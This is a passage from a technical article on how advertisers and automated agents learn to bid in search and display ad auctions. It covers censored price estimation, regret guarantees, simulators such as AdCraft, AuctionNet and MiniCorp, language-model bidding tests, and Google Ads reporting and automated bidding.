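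At 60 cents, all five auctions count and one had that price, so the chance of a higher price is 4/5. At 90 cents, only three auctions count, because the first auction's price was lower and the bid of 80 cents in the fourth was too low to show whether the price was 90 cents. One of the three had a price of 90 cents, so the chance of a higher price, given that the price is at least 90 cents, is 2/3. The chance that the price is above $1.00 is therefore 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, and the chance that a bid of $1.00 wins is 7/15, or about 0.47.

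Filling in the unknown price gives the same answer. Of the three other auctions with prices above 80 cents, one had a price below $1.00, so the fourth auction counts as a third of a win. That makes 2⅓ wins out of five, or 7/15.

Only one auction counts toward the estimate at $1.40, the one the agent won at that price, so the estimated chance of winning with a bid of $1.40 is 100%.

In real keyword auctions, most ads shown get no click. When an ad is shown but not clicked, the agent learns only that the price was at most its bid, so its data include upper bounds as well as lower bounds and exact prices. Amin and colleagues use a related estimator for such doubly censored data.

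### From estimated prices to bids

Once the agent has estimated the chance p(s) of each price, it can calculate the best bid for any remaining budget b and number of auctions t. Let V(b, t) be the clicks it can expect from then on. If it bids a, it can expect

sum over prices s up to a of p(s) × [1 + V(b − s, t − 1)] + P(price > a) × V(b, t − 1)

It chooses the bid that maximizes this total, and the maximum is V(b, t). V is zero when no auctions are left, so the agent works backwards from the end of the period.

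Suppose it has $1.50 left for three auctions. By the estimate above, the price is $0.60 with probability 3/15, $0.90 with probability 4/15 and $1.40 with probability 8/15.

| Bid in the first of the three auctions | Expected clicks from all three |
|---|---|
| $0.60 | 1.26 |
| $0.90 | 1.32 |
| $1.40 | 1.24 |

A bid of $1.40 is sure to win, but it probably uses up nearly the whole budget on one click. A bid of 90 cents leaves a chance of getting two clicks. With only one auction left, the agent should bid $1.40 or more, because it gains nothing by saving money.

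An agent that counted only its wins would give each price a probability of 1/3. It would also bid 90 cents here, but it would expect 1.59 clicks for its money.

The bids also determine what the agent can learn. An agent that always bid 80 cents would never find out whether it needed 90 cents or $9 to win the auctions it lost. If it always bid $2.00, it would learn nearly every price, but by the estimate above it would pay $1.11 a click on average, compared with 77 cents at a bid of $1.00.

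Amin and colleagues' agent starts with an estimate in which all prices up to its budget are equally likely, then always makes the bid that is best under its current estimate. Unlike Kitts and LeBlanc's agent, it places no probe bids, but it still does some exploring because an agent with money left near the end of a period bids high and is then likely to win and see the price.

### The test on adCenter logs

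Amin and colleagues tested this agent, called Greedy Product-Limit, on six months of auction records from Microsoft's adCenter. They used the 100 most-searched keywords and took the price in each auction to be the winning bid for the top position, adjusted for that advertiser's quality score. The agent bid as a new advertiser with an average quality score and won only by beating that price. Each keyword provided ten periods of 100 auctions, and the budget was enough to win about a tenth of them with optimal bidding.

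Four other agents faced the same auctions:

- LuekerLearn uses the same price estimates with a simpler rule, adapted from work by George Lueker. It makes the highest bid whose expected cost is no more than the remaining budget divided by the remaining auctions. With $1.50 for three auctions, it can spend 50 cents on each. Bidding 90 cents costs 36 cents on average and bidding $1.40 costs $1.11, so it bids $1.39, which in the example has the same effect as 90 cents.
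- Fixed-Price Search makes the same bid for a whole period and then adjusts it according to the clicks it received.
- Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, keeps a separate score for every combination of bid, remaining budget and remaining auctions.
- Budget Smoothing calculates its bid from the share of the budget that is left.

In the first experiment, Amin and colleagues drew prices at random from a fixed distribution built from each keyword's records. The second used the logged prices and clicks in their original order. The table gives each agent's clicks as a share of the best possible result.

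| Agent | Random prices, after two periods | Logged prices, after ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy Product-Limit | 95.7% | 90.6% |
| LuekerLearn | 84.5% | 89.6% |
| Fixed-Price Search | 83.5% | 62.5% |
| Q-learning | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Budget Smoothing | 16.0% | 31.1% |

The standard in the first column is the best possible result for an agent that knows the price distribution. In the second, it is the best possible result for an agent that knows every price and click in advance and buys only the cheapest clicks. Reaching 91% of the second standard is impressive, since the logged prices were clearly not draws from a fixed distribution. Some keywords had occasional auctions with prices hundreds of times the average.

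The agents that use the product-limit estimate update it after every auction. Fixed-Price Search learns only once per period, and Q-learning encounters each number of remaining auctions only once per period, so both had little data after ten periods. Amin and colleagues expected both to improve with more data, although Fixed-Price Search could do no better than the best single bid.

That best single bid always gets at least half of the maximum number of clicks. Suppose the most expensive click in the ideal set costs 90 cents. If at least half of the clicks in the set cost less, a constant bid of 89 cents wins all of those. Otherwise, at least half cost exactly 90 cents, and a constant bid of 90 cents wins at least that many within the budget, because no click costs more than the bid.

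On the logged prices, LuekerLearn finished only one point behind Greedy Product-Limit, which suggests that the price estimates mattered more than the exact bidding rule. LuekerLearn tended to fall further behind on keywords whose prices varied the most. Amin and colleagues did not run an agent that ignored its losses, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from handling censored prices correctly.

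The logged rivals also could not react, whereas a real advertiser who started to take the top position might have provoked a bidding war like those seen on Overture. The agent learned the result of every auction, but an advertiser usually sees only totals and averages.

### What the one-place model leaves out

The study modeled each auction as having only one winner, although the logged auctions sold several positions. In the earlier example with three probe bids, a bid of $2.00 won position 2, the most profitable position, between rivals at $3.00 and $1.40. The study's model would count that bid as a loss.

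The simplification also discards information. The bidder in that example found the exact price point below its own bid, but the model records only that the price was above $2.00.

An agent that bids for several positions needs a price distribution for each. It can't estimate these separately, because the price of position 2 is never higher than the price of position 1 in the same auction. It also needs the click volume at each position to decide which one to aim for. Amin and colleagues suspected that they could extend their method to several positions but left that to later work.

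### Inferring rival bids in display auctions

The one-place model fits display advertising better, since each auction sells a single space on a web page. Du, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2019), in *Infer Your Enemies and Know Yourself*, estimated the highest rival bid in such auctions, which then usually followed the second-price rule. Like the product-limit estimator, their model starts from the probability that the price is exactly s given that it is at least s. A neural network predicts this probability from each impression's features, so each impression gets its own price distribution.

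Du and colleagues tested several models on a set of real bidding data, where a lower score meant that a model gave more probability to the actual prices. A single product-limit estimate for all impressions scored 14.0, the best earlier neural network 4.6 and the new model 3.5.

They then gave the model to a bidding agent that learned by trial and error. Its two opponents bid in proportion to the predicted click rate, plus random noise. The impressions came from the logs of iPinYou, a Chinese advertising company, but the three bidders' own bids set the prices. The table shows how many more clicks the agent won with the price model than without it. The budget is given as a share of what the impressions cost in the original logs.

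| Campaign | Budget of one eighth | Budget of one quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2259 | +153% | +266% |
| 2821 | +164% | +2.8% |
| 3358 | +107% | −5.4% |

The two cases showed little or no gain because prices in the simulation were lower than in the logs, so a quarter of the original cost was enough for the agent to win most auctions without help. An agent that wins most auctions sees most prices and has little left to infer.

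The large gains came under favorable conditions, since Du and colleagues trained the price model in advance on simulated auctions between the same bidders, and the opponents never changed their strategies. When all three bidders were learning agents, their shares of the impressions settled after about 100 rounds of 1,000 auctions each with the price models, compared with 200 without them.

Later work on display ads also shows how an agent's own bids limit what it can learn. *Generative Bid Shading in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2025) describes a model that predicts the chance of winning at each bid. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed the part that tries out different bids. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) uses censored price models to estimate from old logs how a new bidding strategy would have performed. The models give the chance that a bid nobody made would have won.

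### What researchers have proved about learning to bid

Amin and colleagues conjectured that Greedy Product-Limit always approaches the best possible result quickly if prices are random draws from a fixed distribution. Two years later, Tran-Thanh, Stavrogiannis and colleagues proved this for a modified version of the algorithm in *Efficient Regret Bounds for Online Bid Optimisation in Budget-Limited Sponsored Search Auctions*.

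They showed that the agent's regret, the difference between what the best strategy would have achieved and what the agent achieves, grows no faster than the square root of the number of auctions, T. If regret were exactly √T clicks, the agent would miss about 32 clicks in 1,000 auctions and 316 in 100,000, so the loss per auction would shrink from 3.2% of a click to 0.3%.

The usual proofs for the product-limit estimator require bids that are independent of the prices, but this agent bases its bids on earlier prices. Tran-Thanh and colleagues therefore replaced that estimator with one designed for dependent data to estimate the prices. Their guarantee still assumes one ad place, prices drawn independently from one distribution with an upper limit, and a particular statistical form for how prices or bids depend on known variables. The guarantee also contains a constant that is hard to work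 out, so advertisers can't use it to calculate how many clicks they will lose.

They reran the agents on Microsoft's data. Greedy Product-Limit still won the most clicks but typically took more than 500 seconds with the largest budget, because it recalculated its whole plan after every auction. LuekerLearn took about 15 seconds. A third agent, which bid at random in the first 5% or 10% of the auctions and then planned once, took less than 10 seconds. Both usually came within about 10% of Greedy Product-Limit's clicks.

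*The (Marginal) Value of a Search Ad* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies a bidder who doesn't know what winning is worth either. A shop whose site already ranks first in the ordinary search results may get the sale without the ad, so the ad is worth only the difference it makes. The bidder sees the outcome with the ad or without it, but never both.

Their estimate of the prices resembles the product-limit method. For each small range of prices, they take the auctions in which the bid was high enough to reveal a price in that range, and calculate the fraction whose price fell there. For the five results above, this gives 1/5 for 60 cents and 1/4 for 90 cents, so a bid of $1.00 would win with probability 0.45, close to the earlier 0.47.

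To get enough data, the agent bids the maximum in roughly the first 110,000 auctions of a million-auction campaign. Its regret then grows no faster than √(dT), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe a search, and no method can do substantially better.

The proof assumes that the average value of an ad is a linear function of those features and that the highest rival bid comes from the same distribution in every auction. It also assumes that searches do not depend on the agent's earlier results. The setting has one ad slot and no budget limit. Wen and colleagues tested a simpler version only on artificial data, since most public data sets do not record clicks on ordinary results.

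Payments make learning easier under the second-price rule. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid and learns nothing more about the rival's bid. In *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study first-price auctions where the censoring is reversed, so the bidder sees the highest rival bid only after a loss. They prove that regret grows at most like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, under several conditions on the prices and on how often the bidder can see them.

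Guarantees for auctions with several winners are harder to find. The earlier *Learning to Bid Without Knowing your Value*, by Feng, Podimata and Syrgkanis, includes search advertising in a general method that compares the agent with the best single bid in hindsight. The method requires the probability of each outcome, as well as whether the agent won or lost. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) covers sales of several identical items at one price, set by the lowest winning bid. If bidders see only their own results, regret must grow at least as fast as T to the power 2/3. The proof uses cases in which the bidder's own bid sets its price. This does not happen in GSP, so the limit does not carry over to keyword auctions.

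Heymann and Sakhi (2026), in *Learning to Bid in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Dynamic Values*, study a setting closer to the reports advertisers receive, in which the bidder sees only combined results at the end of the campaign. The value of a win depends on the time since the last one. They prove that regret can grow logarithmically, but only if the unknown functions in their model are piecewise linear. It grows faster for general smooth functions.

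All the guarantees above for budgeted bidding depend on regular prices. *Learning to Bid in Discriminatory Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a 2019 result by Balseiro and Gur that no bidder with a budget can be sure of low regret if rivals' bids can change arbitrarily, even in second-price auctions.

Rivals' own learning agents are a likely cause of such changes. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026), in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding*, study single-item second-price auctions where every bidder has a budget or a target return. Each bids its value times a multiplier, which it adjusts over time. They prove that no efficient method can guarantee every bidder low regret while respecting those limits, even if the auction platform coordinates the bids. The proof assumes that PPAD-hard problems, for which no fast algorithm is known, cannot be solved quickly.

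Yang and colleagues also simulated three bidders that used common algorithms. The multipliers cycled, much as bids had on Overture, and every bidder's regret grew in proportion to the number of auctions. The theorem concerns the hardest markets, and some others are easier. Yang and colleagues cite Balseiro and Gur's finding that when budgeted bidders all adjust their multipliers, the multipliers can settle if the bidders' values are independent and the market meets a strict condition on how spending responds to the multipliers.

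## Simulators of the 2020s: AdCraft, AuctionNet and markets for language-model agents

Most guarantees for learning to bid assume that prices follow a fixed distribution. In a simulator, a researcher can make that assumption true, or can fill the market with other agents and see what they do. The 2009 game was played by hand-written agents, but most later simulators are used to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error over a very large number of simulated days. The most recent simulators are used to test language models.

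### AdCraft

*AdCraft* (Gomrokchi, Levin and colleagues, 2023) simulates a search campaign run by a single agent. Each day the agent sets a bid for every keyword and one budget for the whole campaign. It then learns its impressions, clicks, cost, conversions and revenue on each keyword.

An agent in the 2009 game saw its rivals' ads and average positions, but AdCraft's reports contain nothing about rivals. They give no positions either, because an ad in AdCraft appears only if it wins the auction. The click rate, the conversion rate and the average revenue per sale are hidden parameters. The simulator also draws a new number of auctions for each keyword every day and never reports it. If impressions fall, the agent can't tell whether fewer people searched or its rival bid more.

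AdCraft simulates auction results in two ways. For an "implicit" keyword, it draws rival bids from a distribution and runs an auction. By default it draws only one bid, representing the highest competing bid. For an "explicit" keyword, it skips the auction and uses one formula to turn the agent's bid into a chance of appearing, along an S-shaped curve, and another to turn it into a random cost below the bid. The experiments used only implicit keywords.

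In an example from Gomrokchi and colleagues, the agent bids 75 cents on a keyword that has 15 auctions that day. The rival bids run from 42 to 81 cents, and the agent wins 12 auctions. Ten searchers click, costing the agent $5.88 in total, and four of them buy, bringing in $5.94. The agent sees these totals but none of the 15 rival bids.

The agent doesn't need the rival's bids, though. AdCraft sells a single ad slot under a second-price rule, so the best strategy, unless the budget runs out, is to bid the full value of a click, which here is its average revenue. On this keyword half the clicks lead to a sale of $1.23 on average, so the best bid is about 61 cents. Gomrokchi and colleagues call such a bid profitable but not fully optimal, because a higher bid brings more clicks. But the expected profit in their formula is highest at that bid. The hard part of AdCraft is estimating what a click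 is worth from a few sales.

The simple baseline agent raises its bid by three cents a day until somebody clicks, then moves towards bidding its running estimate of revenue per click. Over 60 days and 100 keywords, it did well where auctions and sales were frequent and poorly where they were rare, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two.

Gomrokchi and colleagues then trained three standard reinforcement learning methods (A2C, PPO and TD3) for about a million simulated days each. They tested the methods in a dense market, with 128 auctions a day per keyword and an 80% conversion rate, and in a sparse one, with 16 auctions and a 10% conversion rate. A2C and TD3 did better than PPO. TD3 earned the most in total by concentrating on a few very profitable keywords, while A2C did better on the typical keyword, especially in the sparse market.

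Besides the lack of data, the sparse market was difficult because a click was worth less than the rival's typical bid. A sale brought in between 30 cents and $1.50 on average, so at a 10% conversion rate a click was worth 3 to 15 cents, while the rival typically bid between 30 cents and $1.00. On most keywords the right decision was to bid hardly at all, and an agent could do badly just by continuing to bid.

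The agents did worst when the volume, click rates and conversion rates drifted by up to 3% a day, and their scores in the dense market fell by a factor of about a thousand. Over 60 days, daily steps of that size typically move a rate by only about 13% of its starting value. A bidder that found a good bid and kept it would have lost little, so the collapse probably had more to do with how these agents learned than with how fast the market moved. The distribution of the rival's bids stayed fixed even in this test.

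### AuctionNet

Su, Huo and colleagues (2024) argued that AdCraft's simulated competitors, whose bids are drawn from a distribution, cannot fully reflect how competitors affect each other. Their simulator, *AuctionNet*, built at Alibaba and Peking University, puts 48 automated bidders in one market. It models advertising on a shopping platform, where agents bid on individual shoppers instead of keywords.

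The shoppers come from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data. Su and colleagues trained it on Alibaba's records to generate profiles with details such as age, city and past spending. Another network predicts how likely each shopper is to buy from each kind of advertiser. Su and colleagues checked these predictions by showing that the mean squared error was smaller than the standard deviation of the real data. This is a lenient test. For conversion rates across product categories, the squared error was 0.034, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.18, more than twice the standard deviation of 0.07.

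A simulated period has more than 500,000 ad opportunities, divided into 48 steps. At each step an agent chooses one number and bids that number times each shopper's predicted value. The top three bidders get the three slots, and each pays the next bid below its own, but only if the shopper sees the ad. The table shows the five highest bids in one of Su and colleagues' examples, with each bid divided by the chance of a sale in the last column.

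| Advertiser | Chance of a sale | Bid | Slot | Price if seen | Bid per expected sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.04% | 0.2845 | 1 | 0.2702 | 27.5 |
| 22 | 0.70% | 0.2702 | 2 | 0.2154 | 38.4 |
| 15 | 0.51% | 0.2154 | 3 | 0.1832 | 41.9 |
| 39 | 0.62% | 0.1832 | none | – | 29.5 |
| 43 | 0.45% | 0.1099 | none | – | 24.2 |

This shopper saw the first two ads and bought from advertiser 22. Advertiser 15 paid nothing because its ad was never seen.

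AuctionNet hides rivals' budgets and strategies but gives each agent a predicted value for every opportunity, which is assumed to be exact. An AdCraft agent has to learn these values. AuctionNet's logs record the lowest price that would have won a slot, even in auctions the advertiser lost, so an agent trained on them never faces the censored observations that Amin and colleagues' estimator was designed to handle. It also has little need for probe bids, because the single number it sets at each step produces thousands of different bids.

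The market has seven types of agent. One is a simple controller that corrects its spending as it goes. Another, Online LP, treats each step as a budget-splitting problem and solves it greedily. Several others are programs trained on past auctions. Su and colleagues ran seven rounds and changed the order of the agents each time, so that each type got different advertisers and budgets. Online LP scored highest. The learned methods did worse, but Su and colleagues had not adapted them to bidding and expected tuned versions to improve a lot.

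In a harder version of the task, each advertiser also has a target cost per sale. An agent that exceeds the target by 20% keeps 58% of its score. Every method scored lower in this version than in the basic one.

AuctionNet was also the basis of a four-month contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. More than 1,500 teams took part, and the organizers ran nearly ten thousand evaluations.

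### Small reasoning models that know the odds

Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, used AuctionNet's data to ask whether a language model can choose a bid when the hard estimation is already done. The model sees what an impression is worth and a list of five or seven bids, each with its estimated chance of winning. It has to pick the bid with the highest expected profit:

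expected profit = chance of winning × (value − bid)

Suppose a thousand impressions are worth 150, and the model can bid 80 with a 30% chance of winning, 100 with a 55% chance, or 120 with a 75% chance. The expected profits are 21, 27.5 and 22.5, so the model should bid 100.

Khaleti and colleagues estimated the odds from three AuctionNet periods and scored the bids on a fourth. They built 216 such scenarios and another 216 from eBay closing prices, and showed each one with the options in three orders. They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

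The table gives the AuctionNet results. The first column is the expected profit of the chosen bids as a share of the best possible. Picking at random scores 77.6%, and a calculator that applies the formula scores 97.6%. The other columns show how much of the gap between each model's first-column score and the calculator's score the model closed by reasoning. Reasoning length is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

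| Model | Score with no reasoning | Gap closed with 768 tokens | Same, after marking the reasoning as finished | Gap closed with up to 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 72.6% | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| Phi-mini | 77.8% | 24% | 81% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.2% | 80% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 67% | 82% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.9% | 83% | 94% | 100% |
| Granite-8B | 68.2% | 73% | 76% | – |

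Without reasoning, most of the models did worse than chance. With enough tokens to reason, four of them matched the calculator or came close. Phi-mini scored poorly at 768 tokens mostly because the test prompted it for an answer while it was still in its reasoning mode. That answer often differed from the conclusion it had just written.

Arithmetic errors were rare except in Granite-8B. More often, a model ran out of tokens before it finished the list, or wrote down the right profits but did not choose the most profitable bid. The wrong answers tended towards the highest bid on the list. On the eBay scenarios, mistakes at 768 tokens cost the models 7% to 17% of the profit the calculator earned.

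The lean towards high bids is a mistake only because Khaleti and colleagues scored each bidder as if it paid its own bid, whereas AuctionNet charges the next bid down. Every option on the list was below the impression's value, so the highest would have been the right choice in a second-price auction with one place, as in AdCraft. The result is a warning for first-price markets but shows little about keyword auctions. Khaleti and colleagues did not test larger models.

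### Language models in larger bidding systems

Models in this test made only one decision, but other work in 2026 makes a language model part of a system that manages a campaign. *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Kuaishou, splits the job between two models. A larger one reads the campaign's recent results and reasons in words about whether to bid more or less. A smaller one uses that advice and the raw numbers to set the bidding parameter. The design is meant to prevent a fault of earlier learned agents, which sometimes raised their bids when the cost per sale was already far above the target.

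*HOBA* (2026) gives the language model less direct control over bids. Once an hour the model reviews the campaign and sets limits on the bids, and other software chooses the bids within them. The model's inputs include a measure of market competition, while Li and colleagues' system works from the campaign's budget, costs and results. Neither system uses the language model to estimate the individual rivals' price points that TacTex estimated. *Strategy-Aware Parameter-Efficient Adaptation for LLM-based Auto-Bidding* (2026) compares other designs on AuctionNet, some working in text and others directly with numbers.

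*Beyond Independent Values* (2026) tests an auction design using language models as the advertisers. Each model gets a brand profile, a conversation and a shared signal of demand, and returns a bid. One brand bid 5.76 times as much on queries from people ready to buy as on queries from people looking for information.

The instructions given to the models strongly affected how similar rivals' bids were. When the models were prompted to judge the conversation, different brands' bids on the same query had a correlation of 0.78. When they were prompted to calculate, the correlation fell to 0.06, and many bids were close to zero. An agent could therefore learn something about its rivals' bids from its own reading of the query, without a probe, if the rivals were prompted to judge, but almost nothing if they were prompted to calculate.

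### MiniCorp

*MiniCorp* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) simulates a whole company that sells goods on an online marketplace. Language-model agents, all running on GPT-5.6-Sol, hold fixed jobs such as chief executive and advertising lead. They read the company's data, message each other and propose decisions, which take effect the following week.

Sellers bid on individual search queries in a second-price auction for four sponsored positions. The simulator has 1,000 queries, 316 of them from Amazon's autocomplete. It gives each pair of query and product category a hidden multiplier on the conversion rate. A query that seems to describe a product perfectly may therefore bring few sales, and the seller can learn this only by paying for clicks.

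In MiniCorp, sales from ads raise a product's place in the ordinary search results, which brings free clicks later. The 2009 game left out this delayed benefit. In a test of the simulator, each extra dollar of advertising returned only 53 cents within the period studied, so a new company that judged its ads week by week would have good reason to stop. Meanwhile, the gain in unpaid sales grew from 0.5% to 5.8%.

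Zeng and colleagues ran the company twice from the same starting point for 26 weeks. In one run, they told the chief executive, the advertising lead and the finance lead to accept early advertising losses to learn about the market and build up unpaid sales. They gave no such guidance in the other run.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | about $1,700 | about $50 |
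| Revenue | about $31,000 | under $200 |
| Gross profit before advertising | $3,645 | $43 |
| Gross profit after advertising | $1,913 | −$7 |

The guidance served as an exploration rule. TacTex probed on a fixed schedule, whereas these agents mostly stopped exploring unless they were told to continue. One pair of runs isn't enough to tell how much of the profit came from learning which queries sold and how much from the better place in the search results. The advertising comparison measures spending and profit, but not whether the agents knew their rivals' bids.

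The agents did find one improvement that nobody had suggested. They put phrases from high-converting queries in a charger's title, and its weekly sales rose from 91 to 189 at the same price.

### How the simulated rivals respond

MiniCorp's rivals are sellers that follow set policies and had competed with each other for 26 simulated weeks before the new company arrived. They periodically adjust their prices, bids, budgets and choice of keywords according to their own sales and advertising reports. A successful campaign soon shows up in those reports, because 84% of the extra units sold in the advertising test came at competitors' expense.

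Another way to make rivals respond is to let every advertiser learn. Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023), in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*, simulate auctions for one ad place in which each bidder runs a general learning algorithm that gradually favors the bids that have paid best. Each bidder sees only its own payoff, not its rivals' bids or results. Chen and colleagues built the model to compare pricing rules for the seller. They also used it to search for the values per click that would lead such learners to make the bids seen on a real shopping site.

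The table compares what would happen in each market if an agent's bids raised a rival's costs, as a jammer's do.

| Market | Source of the rivals' bids | Likely effect on a rival whose costs rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 game | Agents written by other teams | Varies by agent; AstonTAC bids less on that query |
| AdCraft | Random draws from a fixed distribution | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Learning algorithms | Shifts gradually towards bids that pay better |
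| AuctionNet | Automated bidders with budgets | Runs short of money sooner and may bid differently later in the period |
| Khaleti and colleagues | Prices logged in AuctionNet | None |
| MiniCorp | Sellers with set policies | Changes its bids at a later review, according to its margins |

AdCraft's rivals don't react to an agent's bids, which makes it less realistic in this respect than the game that came 14 years before it. An agent trained in AdCraft can raise its bids repeatedly without ever starting a bidding war. AuctionNet's rivals react, but one agent among 48 has only a small effect on any of them.

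Even the responsive rivals in these markets react only to their own results and cannot single out the agent that probed them. MiniCorp's sellers cannot see each other's private decisions, and Chen and colleagues' learners see only payoffs. On Overture, an advertiser could aim its bids at whoever had jammed it. Bidding wars could still arise in these markets if two such rules happened to push each other's bids up.

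MiniCorp comes closest to being able to measure the cost of provoking a rival. It can save the state of the market and rerun it with a different decision, so researchers could replay the same weeks with and without probe bids and compare the rivals' later bids. Zeng and colleagues used replays to study discounts, empty shelves and advertising spending, but not probe bids.

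## Google Ads: what is disclosed now and who does the estimating

An advertiser on Google Ads, Google's system for selling search ads, has to work from Google's reports, because it cannot save the state of the market and rerun a week as MiniCorp's researchers can. The reports contain more information than an AdCraft agent receives, but less about the order of the ads than TacTex received.

### What the reports contain

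For each keyword, an advertiser sees its impressions, clicks, total cost, average cost per click and conversions. It also sees its impression share, which is its impressions divided by the number Google estimates the ad could have had. An ad with 600 impressions and a 60% share was eligible for about 1,000 auctions, a total that is hidden in AdCraft. Google also reports how much of the missing 40% was lost because the budget ran out and how much because the ad ranked too low. If the second part is 30%, the ad lost about 300 auctions because of its rank. An agent can try several bids and measure how often each one gets the ad onto the page, without using the product-limit method.

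Another report, auction insights, compares the advertiser with named rivals. Google's *Use auction insights to compare performance* lists six statistics for search campaigns, and Google's *Tips for optimizing online sales* explains most of them.

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Impression share | How often the rival's ad appeared, out of the auctions in which the advertiser also competed |
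| Overlap rate | How often the rival's ad appeared when the advertiser's did |
| Position above rate | How often the rival's ad was the higher of the two |
| Outranking share | How often the advertiser ranked above the rival, or appeared when the rival did not |
| Top-of-page rate | How often the rival's ad was above the ordinary search results |
| Absolute top-of-page rate | How often the rival's ad was the very first |

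These statistics don't include a rival's bid, budget, clicks or costs. Pardoe and Stone's filter needs the ranking, and the position above rate gives some information about it, but only as a frequency over many auctions. According to Google's *The auction insights report expands to Report Editor*, an advertiser can chart some of the statistics over time, so it can look for changes after it adjusts its own bid.

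The comparison with named rivals disappears when the advertiser's impression share is below 10%, so the advertiser learns nothing about them from a very low probe bid. TacTex's probe on "null:dvd" appeared in 77 of 718 searches, or 10.7%, and would barely have qualified.

The bid simulator comes closest to doing an agent's work. It uses the past week's auctions to estimate the clicks and cost that a different bid would have brought. Varian had made similar calculations inside Google to estimate the effect of halving each advertiser's bid. The next table shows what a perfect simulator would report for the opening example, in which rivals bid $3.00, $1.40 and $1.20.

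| Bid | Clicks a week | Cost a week | Cost of each extra click |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 210 | $21 | – |
| $1.30 | 420 | $504 | $2.30 |
| $1.50 | 700 | $980 | $1.70 |
| $2.50 | 700 | $980 | – |
| $3.50 | 1,400 | $4,200 | $4.60 |

The gap shows up as two bids with the same result. A bidder who values a click at $4.00 can see, without paying for a probe, that the top position is a bad buy because each extra click there costs $4.60. A real simulator's figures are less precise because they combine thousands of auctions with different rivals. They also assume that rivals would have kept their bids if the advertiser had changed its own, so they cannot predict a bidding war.

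### The end of average position

Until 2019 an advertiser also saw its average position. In February of that year Google announced that it would replace this figure with four metrics it had launched the previous November, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads To Sunset Average Position Metric In September* (2019) reported. Two give the share of an ad's impressions that were above the ordinary results and the share that were in first place. The other two compare the ad's impressions in those places with the number it could have had there.

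Google's reason for dropping average position was that it compared an ad only with other ads. An ad in position 1 could be at the bottom of the page, below the ordinary results, if no ad had qualified for the top. The agency Browser Media reported in *We say bye-bye to Google Ads' average position* that some campaigns in its own accounts with average positions of 1.0 and 1.1 had appeared at the top of the page less often than campaigns at 3.9 and 4.0.

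Google began withdrawing average position in the week of September 30, 2019. According to its *Average position sunset begins the week of September 30th* (2019), Google also disabled every automatic rule that used the figure. This ended rules of the GoToast type, which held an ad in a numbered position. In *Prepare for average position to sunset*, Google product manager Pallavi Naresh suggested a replacement strategy in which the advertiser names the impression share it wants and Google sets the bids automatically.

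An agent that infers prices no longer learns its exact position. In the example with three probes, bids of $1.00, $1.30 and $2.00 won positions 4, 3 and 2. If the page has room for four ads above the ordinary results, the new figures would show all three bids as always at the top of the page and never first. The bidder would still pay $0.10, $1.20 and $1.40, so it would still find the price point just below each bid. But it could no longer tell from its own figures that exactly one rival ranked above it when it bid $2.00. Kitts and LeBlanc's position curve for sealed auctions would have no positions to fit, and TacTex could not reconstruct the ranking, because its method started from every advertiser's exact average position.

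### When Google sets the bid

Many advertisers no longer choose a bid at all. They give Google a target, such as a cost per conversion or a return on spending, and Google sets a separate bid in every auction. In its simplest form the rule is

bid = target cost per conversion × predicted conversion rate for this search

If an advertiser's target is $40 per sale, Google bids $4.00 for a searcher it expects to buy with probability 10%, and 80 cents for one with a probability of 2%. Google can base this prediction on the exact query, the device, the place, the time and what it knows about the searcher. An outside agent doesn't learn most of this before the auction, and it cannot set a new bid for each search.

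A rival that bids this way has no single price. For example, a keyword might have one ad place and 200 available clicks, half from searchers with a 10% chance of buying and half from searchers with a 2% chance. The rival bids $4.00 for the first group and $0.80 for the second. A shop that earns $80 per sale, and whose visitors buy at the same rates, sets one bid for everyone.

| Shop's bid | Clicks | Average cost per click | Conversion rate | Profit |
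|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 100 | $0.80 | 2% | $80 |
| $4.10 | 200 | $2.40 | 6% | $480 |

At $2.00 the shop wins only the searchers its rival didn't much want. Based on its records, a click is worth 2% of $80, or $1.60, so it has no reason to bid even $2.00. It would have to try a bid above $4.00 to discover the better searchers, whose clicks are worth $8.00 each. Kitts and LeBlanc's assumption that a click is worth the same in every position would keep the shop in the less valuable half of this market. Google, bidding on the shop's behalf, would already have the two predictions. This is a good reason to let Google do the estimating, and it depends more on data about searchers than on data about rivals.

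The auctions behind one keyword can also be for different queries with different rivals, because of how Google matches keywords to searches. Until 2014, an advertiser could restrict its ad to searches that matched its keyword exactly, apart from minor grammatical variants. When Google dropped that option, ads entered more auctions, and the auctions had more bidders and higher prices, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The opinion comes from the antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought against Google over search.

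The plaintiffs asked the court to bring exact matching back. Google's side argued that automated bidding had made it largely unnecessary, since the software can bid low on a poor match. Kinshuk Jerath, the plaintiffs' expert on digital marketing, replied that automated bidding only sets the bid for the searches an ad enters, and that keywords determine which searches those are. The judge found too little evidence to justify restoring the option.

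### What an outside agent can still probe

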